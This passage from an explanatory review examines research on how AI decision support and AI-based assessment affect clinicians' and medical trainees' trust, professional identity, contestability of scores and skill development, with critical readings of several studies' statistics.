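| Each extra point of trust on threat | −0.138 | −0.275 to −0.002 |

The researchers expected a required signature to reduce trust, but it had no clear effect. They also expected detailed advice to increase threat because it tells a doctor exactly what to do, but in the raw data, participants who received it reported slightly less threat than the others. Students who have never managed sepsis alone may welcome instructions, in which case experienced doctors might react differently.

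### How an explanation could both raise and lower threat

Ackerhans and colleagues conclude that explanations affect the threat to professional identity in two ways, one of which is through trust (mediation). Their simpler model, which leaves out the other two features, shows how this works.

In this model, an explanation raised trust by 0.465 points, and each extra point of trust went with 0.156 points less threat. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, −0.073. The direct effect is whatever the explanation does to threat apart from trust, and it was 0.138. The total effect is the sum:

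0.138 + (0.465 × −0.156) = 0.138 − 0.073 = 0.065

One plausible reason for these signs is that an explanation may reassure the junior doctor that the alert works, but also show him how much of his own reasoning the software can reproduce. However, neither the direct effect (p = 0.12) nor the total effect (p = 0.43) was statistically significant. The figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.10 to 0.23 for the total effect, so an explanation could have lowered threat slightly, raised it somewhat or had no effect.

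In the fuller model, the direct effect was 0.351 and statistically significant (p = 0.02), and the paper's abstract presents it as a general finding. However, the fuller model appears to let the effect of an explanation depend on the other two features:

effect of explanation = 0.351 + *b* × advice + *c* × signature

Here, "advice" and "signature" are 1 if the system has the feature and 0 if it does not. When both are 0, only the 0.351 remains, as Hayes (2013) shows in *Model Templates for PROCESS for SPSS and SAS*, which sets out models of this type. Igartua and Hayes mention that researchers sometimes misread such coefficients.

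The significant result therefore seems to hold only for a system that explains its score but gives no detailed advice and requires no signature. For that system, the total effect on threat would be about 0.28 points, after subtracting the path through trust (0.508 × 0.138 = 0.07). Ackerhans and colleagues do not report *b* or *c*, so readers can't calculate the effect for the other versions, but it must have been smaller for at least some of them because the average direct effect was only 0.138.

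The signature result needs the same caution, because the 0.339 difference seems to apply only when the system gave no explanation. Across all versions, the correlation between signature and threat implies an average difference of about 0.17 points, so a signature must have added very little to threat when the system did explain its score. Perhaps a signature or an explanation alone makes some people feel that the system is encroaching on their work, and having both makes little further difference.

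A more basic problem is that the researchers randomly assigned the explanation but not trust, which they only measured. Someone who is comfortable with technology may trust the system more and feel less threatened by it, whatever the screen shows. Or feeling threatened may make people trust the system less. Either possibility would distort the estimates of both the indirect and direct effects, because the model calculates the direct effect by holding trust constant. Random assignment fully protects only the estimate of the total effect, which was too small for the experiment to detect.

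The experiment gives fairly good evidence that explanations raise trust and that a required signature makes people expect somewhat less control, but much weaker evidence that explanations threaten professional identity.

### Threat and resistance

Jussupow and colleagues asked whether people who feel threatened also resist AI. Between 2017 and 2019, they surveyed 164 medical students and 42 experienced physicians about "Sherlock", a fictitious system modelled on IBM's Watson, which they deliberately described as powerful enough to be threatening. It recommended treatments in several specialties, and its advice agreed with that of renowned panels of cancer specialists 90% of the time.

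They divided professional threat into threats to recognition (doctors' expertise and status) and threats to capabilities (their autonomy, influence and role in caring for patients). They measured resistance by agreement with statements such as "I do not want Sherlock to change the way I make clinical decisions".

| Average score | Students | Experienced physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to recognition (out of 5) | 3.05 | 2.38 |
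| Threat to capabilities (out of 5) | 3.25 | 2.72 |
| Threat to personal identity (out of 6) | 2.78 | 1.92 |
| Resistance (out of 5) | 3.58 | 3.13 |

Students scored significantly higher on all four. Participants who felt more threatened also tended to be more resistant, with correlations of 0.53 for capabilities, 0.49 for personal identity and 0.38 for recognition. The abstract describes the link with personal identity as negative, but the paper's table gives a positive correlation. In an analysis of both professional threats together, only the threat to capabilities still predicted resistance directly. Doctors' resistance to AI therefore seems to come more from fear of losing control of their work than from fear of losing status.

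The wording probably explains part of this link. Someone who fears having "less control over patient medical decisions" will naturally agree that Sherlock should not change how they make clinical decisions, since the two statements are nearly the same. The recognition scale also includes the fear that the system could replace certain specialties, which is partly a fear of job loss. Resistance here is an attitude towards an imaginary system, so a doctor who agreed with every statement might still follow a real alert.

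Students and physicians in this survey felt much more threatened than participants in the Kiel experiment, even though both threat scales drew on Walter and Lopez. A narrow tool that estimates sepsis risk may be less threatening than one that recommends treatments across specialties, but the samples and the wording also differed, so the comparison can't establish this.

### Students and clinicians in Tübingen

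Students again reported more threat than clinicians in a newer German survey, *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues, 2026). The Tübingen researchers surveyed 93 medical students and 65 clinicians about AI in medicine generally between November 2024 and February 2025, using a six-item threat scale based on Breakwell's theory.

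The average score was 3.13 out of 5, but one item raised it. Participants agreed most strongly that AI will require doctors to keep updating their skills (3.93), and a doctor could agree with that without feeling threatened. The other five items, on topics such as confidence in one's clinical skills, patients' trust and the uniqueness of medical expertise, averaged 2.97, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale.

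The difference between students and clinicians was fairly large (Cohen's *d* = 0.69), or roughly half a point on the scale. It remained after adjustment for age and experience with AI (β = −0.31, p = 0.005). Moldt and colleagues suggest that students may be more sensitive because they are still forming their identity as doctors. That is plausible, but the students were 25 years old on average and the clinicians 37, and a single survey can't separate the effect of training from other differences between the groups.

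Students felt more threatened than clinicians, but lower expectations of AI do not explain the difference. Both groups expected considerable practical benefits, such as quicker diagnoses and earlier detection of problems, with almost identical average scores (3.96 for students and 3.97 for clinicians). People with higher expectations also did not report clearly less threat (β = −0.14, p = 0.11). The estimate is compatible with a small reduction, but telling hospital staff how useful AI will be probably won't reassure them much. The junior doctor may already agree that the alert is useful, and may be worried for that reason.

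In a second part of the study, 68 other clinicians each read one of three cases, assigned by day of birth. In the intensive care case, an AI recommended a treatment that departed from clinical guidelines. In the emergency case, clinicians disagreed with an AI under time pressure. In the cancer case, a doctor and a patient had to decide together about a personalised recommendation that did not follow the guidelines. The clinicians then rated statements about explainability, trustworthiness and responsibility.

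| Average rating out of 5 | Intensive care | Emergency | Cancer | Variation due to the case (η²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 4.47 | 3.92 | 4.54 | 14% |
| Trustworthiness | 3.11 | 3.21 | 3.33 | 1% |
| Responsibility | 4.36 | 4.16 | 4.45 | 3% |

The explainability ratings measure how much clinicians wanted to understand the AI's decision, not how well they understood it. They wanted this less in the emergency case (p = 0.007), perhaps because they had little time or because the AI had not departed from a guideline. The other differences were not significant, but with groups of 21 to 24 people, the study could reliably detect only large ones. The responsibility statements measured a single attitude poorly (Cronbach's α = 0.35), so their average is hard to interpret.

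The researchers also asked clinicians to weigh explainability, trust and responsibility against one another. Clinicians were more inclined to put explanation before trust (3.57 to 4.00 across the three cases) than trust before explanation (2.42 to 2.65). They were lukewarm about the idea that clear accountability makes transparency less necessary (3.10 to 3.52), so settling who is responsible for a decision would not be enough to satisfy many of them. All the clinicians were taking a course in medical teaching, which may have made them unusually reflective about responsibility. The researchers did not measure identity threat in this part of the study, so its results can't show whether a good explanation makes clinicians feel more secure in their role.

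### How colleagues judge a doctor who uses AI

Professional identity also depends on recognition from colleagues, and doctors have some reason to worry about this. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, a US hospital system, to rate a fictional physician who recommends a new drug to a patient with diabetes. In the three randomly assigned versions, the physician used no AI, used generative AI as the main tool for the decision, or used it only to verify the decision.

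| Physician's use of AI | Clinical skill (out of 7) | Competence (out of 7) | Patient's healthcare experience (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| To verify the decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| As the main tool | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

The drop of more than two points in competence ratings is very large for a seven-point scale, especially since the physician recommended the same drug in every version. Half of the clinical skill score was a rating of how appropriate that recommendation was, so participants seem to have thought less of the same decision because AI had contributed to it. Yet they rated generative AI as moderately useful for making clinical assessments accurate (4.30 out of 7), and generative AI customised for their own hospital as more useful (4.96).

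When the physician used AI only to verify her judgement, colleagues' ratings of her competence recovered a little over half of the loss. This suggests that colleagues care whether the physician made the judgement herself, though they still rated her lower for having AI check it.

The physician in the experiment's comparison group had no help of any kind, so it is unclear how much of the penalty is specific to AI. A physician who phoned a specialist or looked up the drug in a guideline might also have been rated lower, and Yang and colleagues cite research in which asking for advice made people seem less competent. The participants were volunteers from a mailing list of about 4,000 clinicians. They answered in August and September 2024, and Yang and colleagues expect attitudes to change as AI becomes more common.

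The penalty may not apply to a ward alert. The fictional physician chose to consult an AI, which colleagues could take as a sign that she needed it. Nobody on the surgical ward chose the sepsis alert, and everyone sees it, so responding to it reveals little about the junior doctor's ability. Ignoring it might look worse than responding. But if he asks a chatbot what to do about the alert, he has a reason not to tell his colleagues that he asked.

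### Whether contestability protects identity

None of these studies tested whether being able to contest AI advice makes clinicians feel less threatened. Participants in the Kiel experiment could not correct a value, refuse to sign or send anyone an objection. Ackerhans and colleagues still recommend that humans be able to overrule AI advice, which is sensible but goes beyond what they tested.

If being a doctor means using expert judgement on a patient's behalf, AI threatens that identity when the doctor's judgement stops making a difference. An override lets a doctor's judgement count for one patient, but successfully contesting the AI's advice can also change the system. If the hospital recalibrates the model for surgical wards because of the junior doctor's objection, his knowledge has improved a system that seemed to make it redundant, and his colleagues have acknowledged his contribution.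 That would protect both capabilities and recognition, as Jussupow and colleagues use the terms.

Some indirect evidence supports this. Fear of losing control was the threat most closely tied to resistance, and contestability preserves control. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, colleagues thought better of the physician when she made the decision before consulting AI. *Adoption of clinical decision support systems in a developing country* (Esmaeilzadeh, Sambasivan and colleagues, 2015) reports that physicians who perceived more interactivity felt less threat to their autonomy. That finding is only weak support, because a doctor can interact a great deal with a system whose advice never changes.

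The most serious objection is that a right to contest AI advice can become a duty to check all of it, which adds work and blame for doctors who already expect to be liable. A procedure for objections has to record who objected, when and why, so the hospital's records also show who did not object. If the junior doctor follows a bad recommendation and the patient comes to harm, someone can ask why he did not use the procedure. The Kiel result on signatures suggests that this kind of accountability can feel threatening.

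Defenders of contestability can reply that a signature is almost the opposite of what they propose, since participants in Kiel took responsibility for the prediction without gaining any influence over it. Doctors might mind signing much less if they could also object in writing and expect an answer. This is a good reply, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a real hospital would probably introduce the right to object together with a record of who used it.

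A better solution is to limit what the doctor has to check. Ackerhans and colleagues want legal standards that free individual practitioners from the duty to actively validate the AI's information. Taken literally, that goes too far, because a mistyped heart rate might then go unnoticed. But the hospital could be responsible for whether the model works on surgical patients, and the doctor for examining the woman and checking the values he can easily verify. He could still object to the model, but staying silent would not make him responsible for it.

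Contestability could also make the threat worse. If a hospital investigates ten of a doctor's objections and finds that the alert was right in nine cases, he learns that his judgement is poorer than he thought. A system that let him quietly ignore the alert would have spared him that lesson. Patients are probably better off if he learns it, so a hospital should not treat reducing identity threat as a goal in itself. The easiest way to reduce the threat would be to let doctors win every dispute. Jussupow and colleagues warn that threatened physicians may reject AI advice as soon as it contradicts them, and a procedure that accepted weak objections would give them a respectable way to do so.

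Some doctors may avoid the threat by changing what they take pride in. Several participants in the survey by Jussupow and colleagues planned to concentrate on soft skills and leave analytical decisions to AI. They might feel comfortable working with a sepsis alert, but they would be less able to tell when its risk estimate of 22% was wrong.

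## AI that teaches and assesses clinicians

The junior doctor on the surgical ward is still in training, and he may work with other AI besides the sepsis alert. In the skills laboratory, software might coach him while he practises on a simulator. His training programme might use software to score a video of him operating, and count the score towards his promotion. He also uses the sepsis alert to treat patients while still learning to recognise sepsis without it.

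A mistake does different harm in each of these cases. Bad coaching teaches the trainee a bad habit. A wrong score could set his training back a year, or let him operate before he is safe. A wrong alert can harm a patient, but even an alert that is always right could harm the trainee's education if he stops working out for himself who is ill.

### Formative and summative assessment

Teachers use formative assessment to help a trainee improve, and summative assessment to decide whether the trainee passes or progresses. The same software can serve both purposes. Nguyen, Ha and Mai (2026), in *AI-Assisted Formative Assessment in Clinical Education*, point out that an AI output can be formative in a coaching conversation, summative if it determines progression, and harmful if people accept it as a verdict without questioning it. *Continuous monitoring of surgical bimanual expertise using deep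 neural networks* describes a system that can give a trainee live cues during a simulated operation or produce a summative assessment afterwards.

A hypothetical example shows why the purpose of an assessment matters. Suppose software assesses 200 trainees, of whom 20 are not ready to operate, and judges 90% of each group correctly. It marks 18 of the 20 unready trainees as unready, along with 18 of the 180 who are ready. If the result leads only to more practice, 18 ready trainees spend an afternoon on a skill they already have. If the result decides who passes, half of the 36 who fail should have passed.

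Nguyen and colleagues therefore want AI feedback to be one low-stakes source of information among many. They recommend that trainees be able to question it and request human review when it comes up in an assessment meeting, and they want an appeal process for any higher-stakes use. Their paper is a viewpoint that offers these recommendations as proposals to test locally.

### How CORE-MI scores a counsellor

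Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling, common in addiction treatment, in which the counsellor helps clients find their own reasons to change. According to *Design feasibility of an automated, machine-learning based feedback system for motivational interviewing* (2019), the best way to teach it is for experts to observe sessions and give feedback, but this is slow and expensive. CORE-MI (Counselor Observer Ratings Expert for Motivational Interviewing) rates sessions automatically. Its designers were the researchers who named contestability as a design principle in 2017.

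The tool works in five steps:

1. The counsellor records a session.
2. The software works out who is speaking and transcribes the words.
3. It gives each of the counsellor's statements a code. Reflections and open questions count as adherent to motivational interviewing, while unsolicited advice and confrontation count as non-adherent.
4. It calculates an adherence score from these counts, rates the whole session for empathy and supportiveness, and combines the measures into a score for fidelity to the method.
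5. The counsellor sees a report with the scores, the counts and the recording, colour-coded by speaker.

The software learned the codes from about 300,000 statements, taken from 356 sessions, that psychology experts had coded, according to Northeastern University's *How good is your therapist?* (2018). The article reports that the tool was about 90% accurate compared with a human expert. An abstract by David Atkins in *Proceedings of the 4th Biennial Conference* of the Society for Implementation Research Collaboration says the algorithms used how people spoke as well as their words.

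Empathy is probably the hardest score to dispute. A counsellor can find the pieces of advice that lowered her adherence score, but she can't trace a low empathy score to a single statement, because the software predicts how a trained observer would rate the whole session. *Rate My Therapist*, which describes the first system to rate empathy automatically from a recording, also used human ratings as its standard. A client who felt understood might disagree with both ratings.

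Adherence scores can also miss context. Suppose the software counts eight adherent statements and two pieces of unsolicited advice in a session, for an adherence score of 80%. But before giving one piece of advice, the counsellor raised her eyebrows to ask permission and the client nodded. Motivational interviewing allows advice with permission, so her score should be 90%. She can find the statement in the report and explain the mistake in a sentence, but the recording doesn't show the nod, so her supervisor would have to decide whether to believe her.

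### Novice and experienced counsellors

Hirsch, Soma and Merced (2018), in *It's hard to argue with a computer*, had 10 novice and 11 experienced counsellors record a mock session and then interviewed them about their reports. The novices seemed willing to accept their scores because they saw them as objective. The experienced counsellors were more likely to question scores that did not match their own view of their performance.

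Without knowing which disputed scores were wrong, we can't tell from the interviews whether the experienced counsellors used the tool better. An expert who questions a low score may have found a coding error, or she may be protecting her good opinion of herself. If the software is right nine times in ten, a novice who accepts a score is usually making a sensible choice. But she will probably accept the wrong scores too, and she is the person least able to recognise them as mistakes.

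Learners accept some kinds of AI feedback more readily than others. Pitt's *Assessment and feedback in the AI era* describes research in which students writing in a second language accepted AI corrections to their grammar much more often than AI criticism of their ideas. The students knew what they had meant to say, which gave them grounds to object. A novice counsellor may not yet have a clear idea of what a good session sounds like, and so may have less basis for questioning AI feedback on one.

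All 21 counsellors told Hirsch and colleagues that CORE-MI could be used in supervision, especially as a starting point for a trainee and supervisor to discuss a session. Four worried that employers could misuse it. The review *Technology-Based Methods for Training Counseling Skills in Behavioral Health* reports that, in an evaluation with 21 providers, more than 80% of users found the tool easy to use and intended to adopt it.

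The counsellors also expressed high trust in the model. Hirsch told Northeastern University that this trust probably came from extensive news coverage of advances in AI and the public's positive view of the technology. If he is right, much of it had little to do with how well CORE-MI scores counselling. He encourages therapists to speak up when they disagree with an assessment. The 2018 interviews recorded such disagreements but did not test whether a well-founded objection would change a score. They also did not measure professional identity, although a low score for empathy could easily threaten a counsellor's sense of being good at the job.

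By 2018, the technology was in use at a university training clinic and a network of opioid treatment centres. Later work at a university counselling centre used an automated rating tool on more than 5,000 recordings, but it mainly examined how well the software matched human raters, so it can't show whether trainees there accepted or disputed their scores. Creed, Oziel and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge and Attitudes toward an Artificial Intelligence-Based Fidelity Measurement*, asked 18 therapists and 12 clinical leaders for their views on automated ratings of cognitive behavioural therapy, but those views aren't evidence of how people respond to their own bad scores.

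### Whether automated coaching improves counselling

There is better evidence that feedback of this kind can change what learners do. The review of training methods describes a randomised study in which 151 non-clinicians either practised with a text-based conversational agent that coached them or received no training. The coached group used more open questions and reflections while the coaching lasted.

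Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise with a simulated patient built on a language model, either with or without AI feedback. Those who received feedback got better at using reflections and questions, while those who only practised did not improve, and their use of empathy got worse. Without feedback, they may have rehearsed their existing habits, which for novices often include offering solutions too early.

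These studies measured skills shortly after training, and neither shows that the counsellors' later clients did better. *The feasibility and acceptability of automated feedback and deliberate practice* (Malins, Figueredo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary practice, with a 10-week programme that gave therapists who treat anxiety and depression automated feedback on the contents of their sessions. It was a feasibility study, too early a stage to establish whether patients benefit.

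### AI tutors for surgical students

The best-known trials of AI coaching in surgery come from a simulation group at McGill University in Montreal. Students use both hands to remove a virtual brain tumour while the simulator records their movements and the force they apply. The group's first AI tutor, the Virtual Operative Assistant, compares these measurements with those of experts and gives the student feedback on what to change.

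In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, Fazlollahi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 70 medical students to the AI tutor, remote instruction by an expert, or no feedback. Each student removed five practice tumours and then a more complex, realistic one. *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* reports a similar trial with 97 trainees. It compared an instructor in the same room with a newer system, the Intelligent Continuous Expertise Monitoring System (ICEMS), which gives advice during the operation.

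In both trials, trainees taught by the AI did better than those taught by the expert on a score that the AI calculated. When human experts rated the realistic operation without knowing how each trainee had learned, they found no clear difference between the two groups.

The human ratings are the fairer comparison because an AI tutor teaches students to improve the same measurements it uses for scoring, which biases its score in their favour. Matching an expert instructor is still useful if the software is available whenever students want to practise. However, the lack of a clear difference in trials of this size does not prove that the two kinds of teaching are equally good.

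Students taught by the AI tutor improved on the skills it taught, but it also made them less efficient in some movements it did not teach. *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* found this by comparing 46 students from the first trial, taught either by the AI or without feedback, with 14 experts. A human instructor would probably have noticed that a student was becoming slow and overcautious. Nguyen and colleagues warn more generally that a simulator can reward economy of movement without adequately capturing how gently the surgeon handles tissue.

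Of the 23 students who had used the AI tutor, 22 said they would prefer to learn from an expert and the AI together, and one preferred the AI alone.

### AI data in the hands of an instructor

*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a systematic review, distinguishes AI that replaces the expert's feedback from AI that gives the expert performance data. Giglio and colleagues compared these approaches in a McGill trial published in JAMA Surgery in 2025. One group of medical students received spoken feedback from the AI system ICEMS, a second heard the same words from a human instructor, and a third received advice that an instructor tailored to each student after seeing the AI's assessment.

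Students who received tailored instruction performed better than those taught by the AI alone, and transferred more of their skill to the realistic operation. This result is more convincing than the earlier results favouring the AI, because the main measure was again the AI's own score, which should have favoured the AI tutor. The study also usefully included a group that heard identical words from a person, which helps separate the value of a human voice from the value of human judgement.

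Tailored instruction also lets the student contest feedback by adding context. Suppose ICEMS lowers a student's score because she stopped moving the instrument. She can tell the instructor that blood had hidden the edge of the tumour and she was waiting until she could see it. The instructor can then praise the pause instead of correcting it, although the AI's score stays the same.

The trials were not designed to test this kind of exchange. In the 2022 trial, the McGill researchers measured students' emotions and mental effort, and found no clear difference in mental effort between the groups. Neither outcome measures professional identity or trust, since a student can feel calm while learning from a tutor she doesn't trust. Most of the participants were medical students, who had less of a surgeon's identity to threaten than a fifth-year resident.

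### Scoring surgical skill

Automated scoring uses what a camera, sensor or simulator can record, such as an instrument's path, the smoothness of a movement, the force on tissue or the direction of the surgeon's gaze. *Automated and Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Derived Performance Assessment in Surgical Simulation* (Khalifa, Tahhan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 29 studies of such systems. The results below come from four of them.

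| Task | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moving small objects between pegs | Video and simulator data | 95% agreement with expert raters |
| Dissecting pig tissue in a training box | Motion capture | Correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with an expert rating scale |
| Removing a virtual brain tumour | Movement and force | 92% accuracy in classifying skill |
| Laparoscopic (keyhole) bowel surgery | Video of operations | Correlation of 0.54 with manual scores |

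The software agreed least with people on the operation most like the one the woman on the ward had. A correlation of 0.54 means the automated scores account for only about 29% of the variation in the manual ones (0.54² = 0.29). It would not be surprising if agreement fell as tasks became more realistic, though four studies with different methods can't establish that it always does. There is a clear right way to move a peg, but a surgeon working around scar tissue may have good reasons for an unusual movement.

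Validating a score takes several kinds of evidence. Construct validity usually means that experts score higher than novices. Criterion validity means that the score agrees with an accepted measure, such as expert ratings. Predictive validity means that the score forecasts a later outcome that matters. For a training programme, that outcome would ideally be how safely the trainee operates on patients.

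Many of the reviewed studies tested whether software could tell skill groups apart. This is a weak test for summative use, where a programme needs to distinguish a resident who is ready to operate from one who needs another six months of training. Programmes rarely need help telling a medical student from a consultant. The continuous monitoring study comes closer to testing the finer distinction, because trainees with more years of training showed more of the movement patterns typical of experts. The study also notes that experts sometimes perform like less-skilled clinicians.

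Khalifa and colleagues found that studies reported validity and reliability inconsistently and often relied on data from one institution. At least five of the 29 studies used JIGSAWS, a public collection of robotic surgery recordings that features only eight surgeons. Software can do very well on these recordings without learning much about surgeons in general.

Another review suggests that the published results may be too favourable. *Artificial intelligence applications in surgical education and training* (Tene, Valverde Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) included 21 studies and classified the effects as "positive" in 76.2% and "increased" in the other 23.8%. It is unlikely that every reasonable attempt to use AI in surgical training succeeds, so some disappointing results have probably gone unpublished. The review did not formally assess the quality of the studies, many of which were small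 and took place at a single centre.

### Bias and explanations in surgeon assessment

AI scores can be accurate on average and still be unfair to some surgeons. In *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills*, Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023) used videos of robotic surgery from three hospitals to study SAIS, an AI system that rates skills such as needle handling and needle driving from video. As *Bias in AI-based models for medical applications* explains, they looked for "underskilling", when the AI rates a good performance as poor, and "overskilling", when it rates a poor performance as good. The rates of both errors differed between groups of surgeons.

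Suppose the AI gives poor ratings to 40 video clips from each of two groups of surgeons. Experts agree with 36 of these ratings in one group but only 28 in the other. The AI's low ratings are then wrong 10% of the time for the first group and 30% for the second. A surgeon from the second group who gets a low score has much better grounds to object, but she can't know this unless the hospital has compared the groups.

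Kiyasseh and colleagues reduced the bias by using explanations to train the AI rather than showing them to surgeons. Human experts marked the parts of the videos that were relevant to their assessment, and the researchers trained the AI to highlight the same parts. This also made its ratings more accurate. One plausible reason is that a model that has to find the moment when the needle slips is less likely to rely on irrelevant features of the video.

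A trainee could also use the highlights to contest her score, for example by going to a moment the AI had marked and explaining that an assistant had moved the tissue. But *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* found that the original system's highlights were less reliable for some groups of surgeons than for others, so some trainees would have had worse explanations to use when disputing their scores. Training the system on human explanations reduced this problem too.

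Neither study measured whether surgeons trusted their scores, and neither gave them a way to appeal. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report* (Kinross, Lam and colleagues, 2025), a strategy for UK colorectal surgery, lists "contestability and redress" among the practices the specialty should adopt for clinical AI. It also warns that constant measurement of surgeons' work could create an unhealthy culture of surveillance. An appeal procedure would not remove that threat, because surgeons would still know that software was monitoring every operation.

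### Learning with decision support

Decision support can affect learners' skills even when it doesn't assess them. Educators distinguish deskilling, the loss of a skill, from "never-skilling", the failure to acquire it. Never-skilling is the greater risk for junior doctors. If alerts always determine which patients they examine, they may become good at responding to alerts but never learn to notice a sick patient without one.

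The most striking evidence so far is about deskilling. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these patients before and 22.4% after.

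The drop is worrying, but the study was observational, and the patients examined without AI may have differed before and after AI was introduced. The doctors were also experienced and had learned to find adenomas without help, so the study can't show what happens to someone who trains with AI from the start.

The clearest experiment on that question comes from school mathematics. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand Turkish pupils, some of whom had a standard chatbot during practice sessions. These pupils solved more practice problems than those without AI but did 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. A ward differs from a classroom in many ways, but like the standard chatbot, the sepsis alert gives the junior doctor an answer before he has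 tried the problem.

Measuring never-skilling in doctors properly would take years, because researchers would have to follow trainees who learned with and without an alert, then test both groups without it. The short studies that Nguyen and colleagues describe can't do this, and they mostly measure satisfaction, usability or immediate test results. Trainees might lose nothing important if the AI will always be available. That argument is stronger for calculating drug doses than for recognising sepsis, because somebody has to notice when the alert has missed a case.

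### Supervising a trainee who uses AI

Nguyen and colleagues recommend that learners first attempt a task alone, then compare their answer with the AI's, critique both, and choose one or two things to change next time. In an exercise on diagnosis, students would mark each AI suggestion as accepted, modified, rejected or uncertain, and justify the decision using guidelines.

On the ward, this would mean that the junior doctor examines the woman and writes down his estimate of her risk before he sees the model's 22%. The hospital can't hide an urgent alert for the sake of his education, but the nurse could see it at once and call him. If he writes 5%, he then has to explain the gap between his estimate and the model's, and he may learn something whichever is closer. The routine would be a bad idea for a patient who is collapsing.

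*Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) focuses on supervisors and presents an approach called DEFT-AI. The supervisor asks how the trainee reached a conclusion and used the AI, examines the evidence with them, gives feedback, teaches whatever was missing, and recommends how they should use AI in future. A consultant could do this in a few minutes after the junior doctor has seen the patient. It could be especially useful when the doctor agreed with the alert, because nobody would otherwise ask whether they had an independent reason.

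This conversation would also give the trainee someone to consider his objections and hear about the walk to the bathroom. But a consultant may know no more than he does about how the model was trained. She could also pass on her own habits, including bad ones such as dismissing every alert on a surgical ward. Both ideas are proposals, and no trial seems to have shown that either prevents skill loss or changes trainees' trust or professional identity.

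The consultant may also write the report that decides whether the trainee progresses. If he expects her to mark him down for disagreeing with an accurate alert, he has a reason to look at the 22% first and write an estimate close to it. His training programme could prevent this by excluding his estimates from summative assessment, but it would have to tell him before he writes the first one.

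## Whether the clinical findings carry over to trainees

Most of the evidence on trust and identity is about clinical advice. Trainees may respond to more than the advice itself, for example by adjusting an estimate to please the consultant who assesses them. Nguyen and colleagues draw on research suggesting that clinicians' trust and professional identity depend on whether they can understand, contest and contextualise AI outputs. They infer that AI feedback could put learners' professional identity and their relationships with supervisors at risk, but add that no study of AI-assisted formative assessment has yet shown this directly.

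This is an argument by analogy, and it needs five premises:

1. Trainees are like the people in the clinical studies.
2. They stand in the same relation to the AI's output.
3. They can check the output equally well.
4. A challenge costs them the same.
5. Their professional identity is equally settled.

Some of these premises can fail without ruining the whole argument, because different findings depend on different premises.

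### The same people in a different role

Much of the evidence used to describe clinicians comes from students. They made up nearly all of the participants in the Kiel experiment and most of those in the main Tübingen survey and the survey about Sherlock. The findings on identity may therefore already apply to trainees.

The students in Kiel were judging advice about a patient, and nobody scored them. Their answers are evidence of how students react to clinical advice, not of how they would react to a bad mark. If anything, the large number of students is a reason to be cautious about applying the results to consultants.

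Learners and teachers can also be the same people. Phillips and Harrison (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Generative AI in Postgraduate Health Professions Education Assessments*, interviewed four educators and four learners on UK courses that train health professionals to teach. The two groups had similar views of generative AI in assessment, perhaps because all the educators had once been learners in the field and all the learners did some teaching. Eight interviews, mostly about written coursework, can't show how the participants would respond to a low score from software.

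Findings from studies of experienced clinicians are less likely to carry over to trainees. The critical care physicians who turned poor sepsis advice into good treatment drew on years of practice that trainees don't have.

### A verdict about oneself

The biggest weakness in the analogy between clinicians and trainees is that trainees who contest an assessment are disputing a verdict about themselves and benefit if they win, whereas clinicians are judging advice about a patient.

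Doctors may also act out of self-interest, dismissing an alert to save time or following it to avoid blame. But they usually want a patient's risk estimate to be accurate, so they have reason to object whether it is too high or too low. Trainees, by contrast, have little reason to report a score of their own that is too high.

Suppose software assesses 1,000 trainees, wrongly failing 50 and wrongly passing another 50. If everyone wrongly failed appeals and wins, the programme corrects half of the errors. The 50 trainees who wrongly passed are still not ready to treat patients unsupervised. An appeal procedure protects trainees, but patients need another safeguard, such as a human check on a random sample of passes.

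When trainees have a stake in a score, their objections are weaker evidence of a mistake. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of every 100 low scores are wrong. If the scores are only for coaching, trainees might dispute 10 of the 20 wrong scores and 8 of the 80 right ones, so most challenges would be correct. If the scores decide who progresses, trainees might dispute 18 of the wrong scores and 40 of the right ones. Reviewers would then hear about nearly every wrongly low score, but only 18 of the 58 challenges would be correct. A reviewer therefore has to consider the trainee's reasons and can't infer much from the objection alone.

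Hirsch and colleagues originally proposed contestability for assessment, so the idea doesn't need to carry over from clinical decision support. But the findings on how often clinicians accept or reject advice about someone else may not carry over to trainees.

### What a trainee can check

The junior doctor can check a sepsis alert by feeling the patient's pulse, ordering a lactate test and examining the patient again at ten o'clock. He has no such test for an AI's score of how well he handled a case. The nearest equivalent is a second assessment by an expert who has not seen the score.

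Trainees have the advantage of knowing what they were trying to do, but beginners, like the novice counsellors who used CORE-MI, may not know whether it was the right thing to do.

Trainees also can't easily find out how accurate a score is. Sykes and Khan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Orthopaedic Training*, report that the accuracy of automated skill scores ranged from about a third to over 90%, depending on the skill and the data. The scores are largely unproven outside the settings in which developers tested them. A trainee with a low score for handling instruments would need to know where in that range the accuracy of his score falls.

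Predictions about trainees are even harder to check. Sykes and Khan describe models that forecast a trainee's learning curve from the first few attempts at a task, which could identify people at risk of not becoming competent in time. If those trainees get extra teaching and become competent, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the teaching worked, just as nobody can tell whether a sepsis alert was wrong when the patient recovers after antibiotics.

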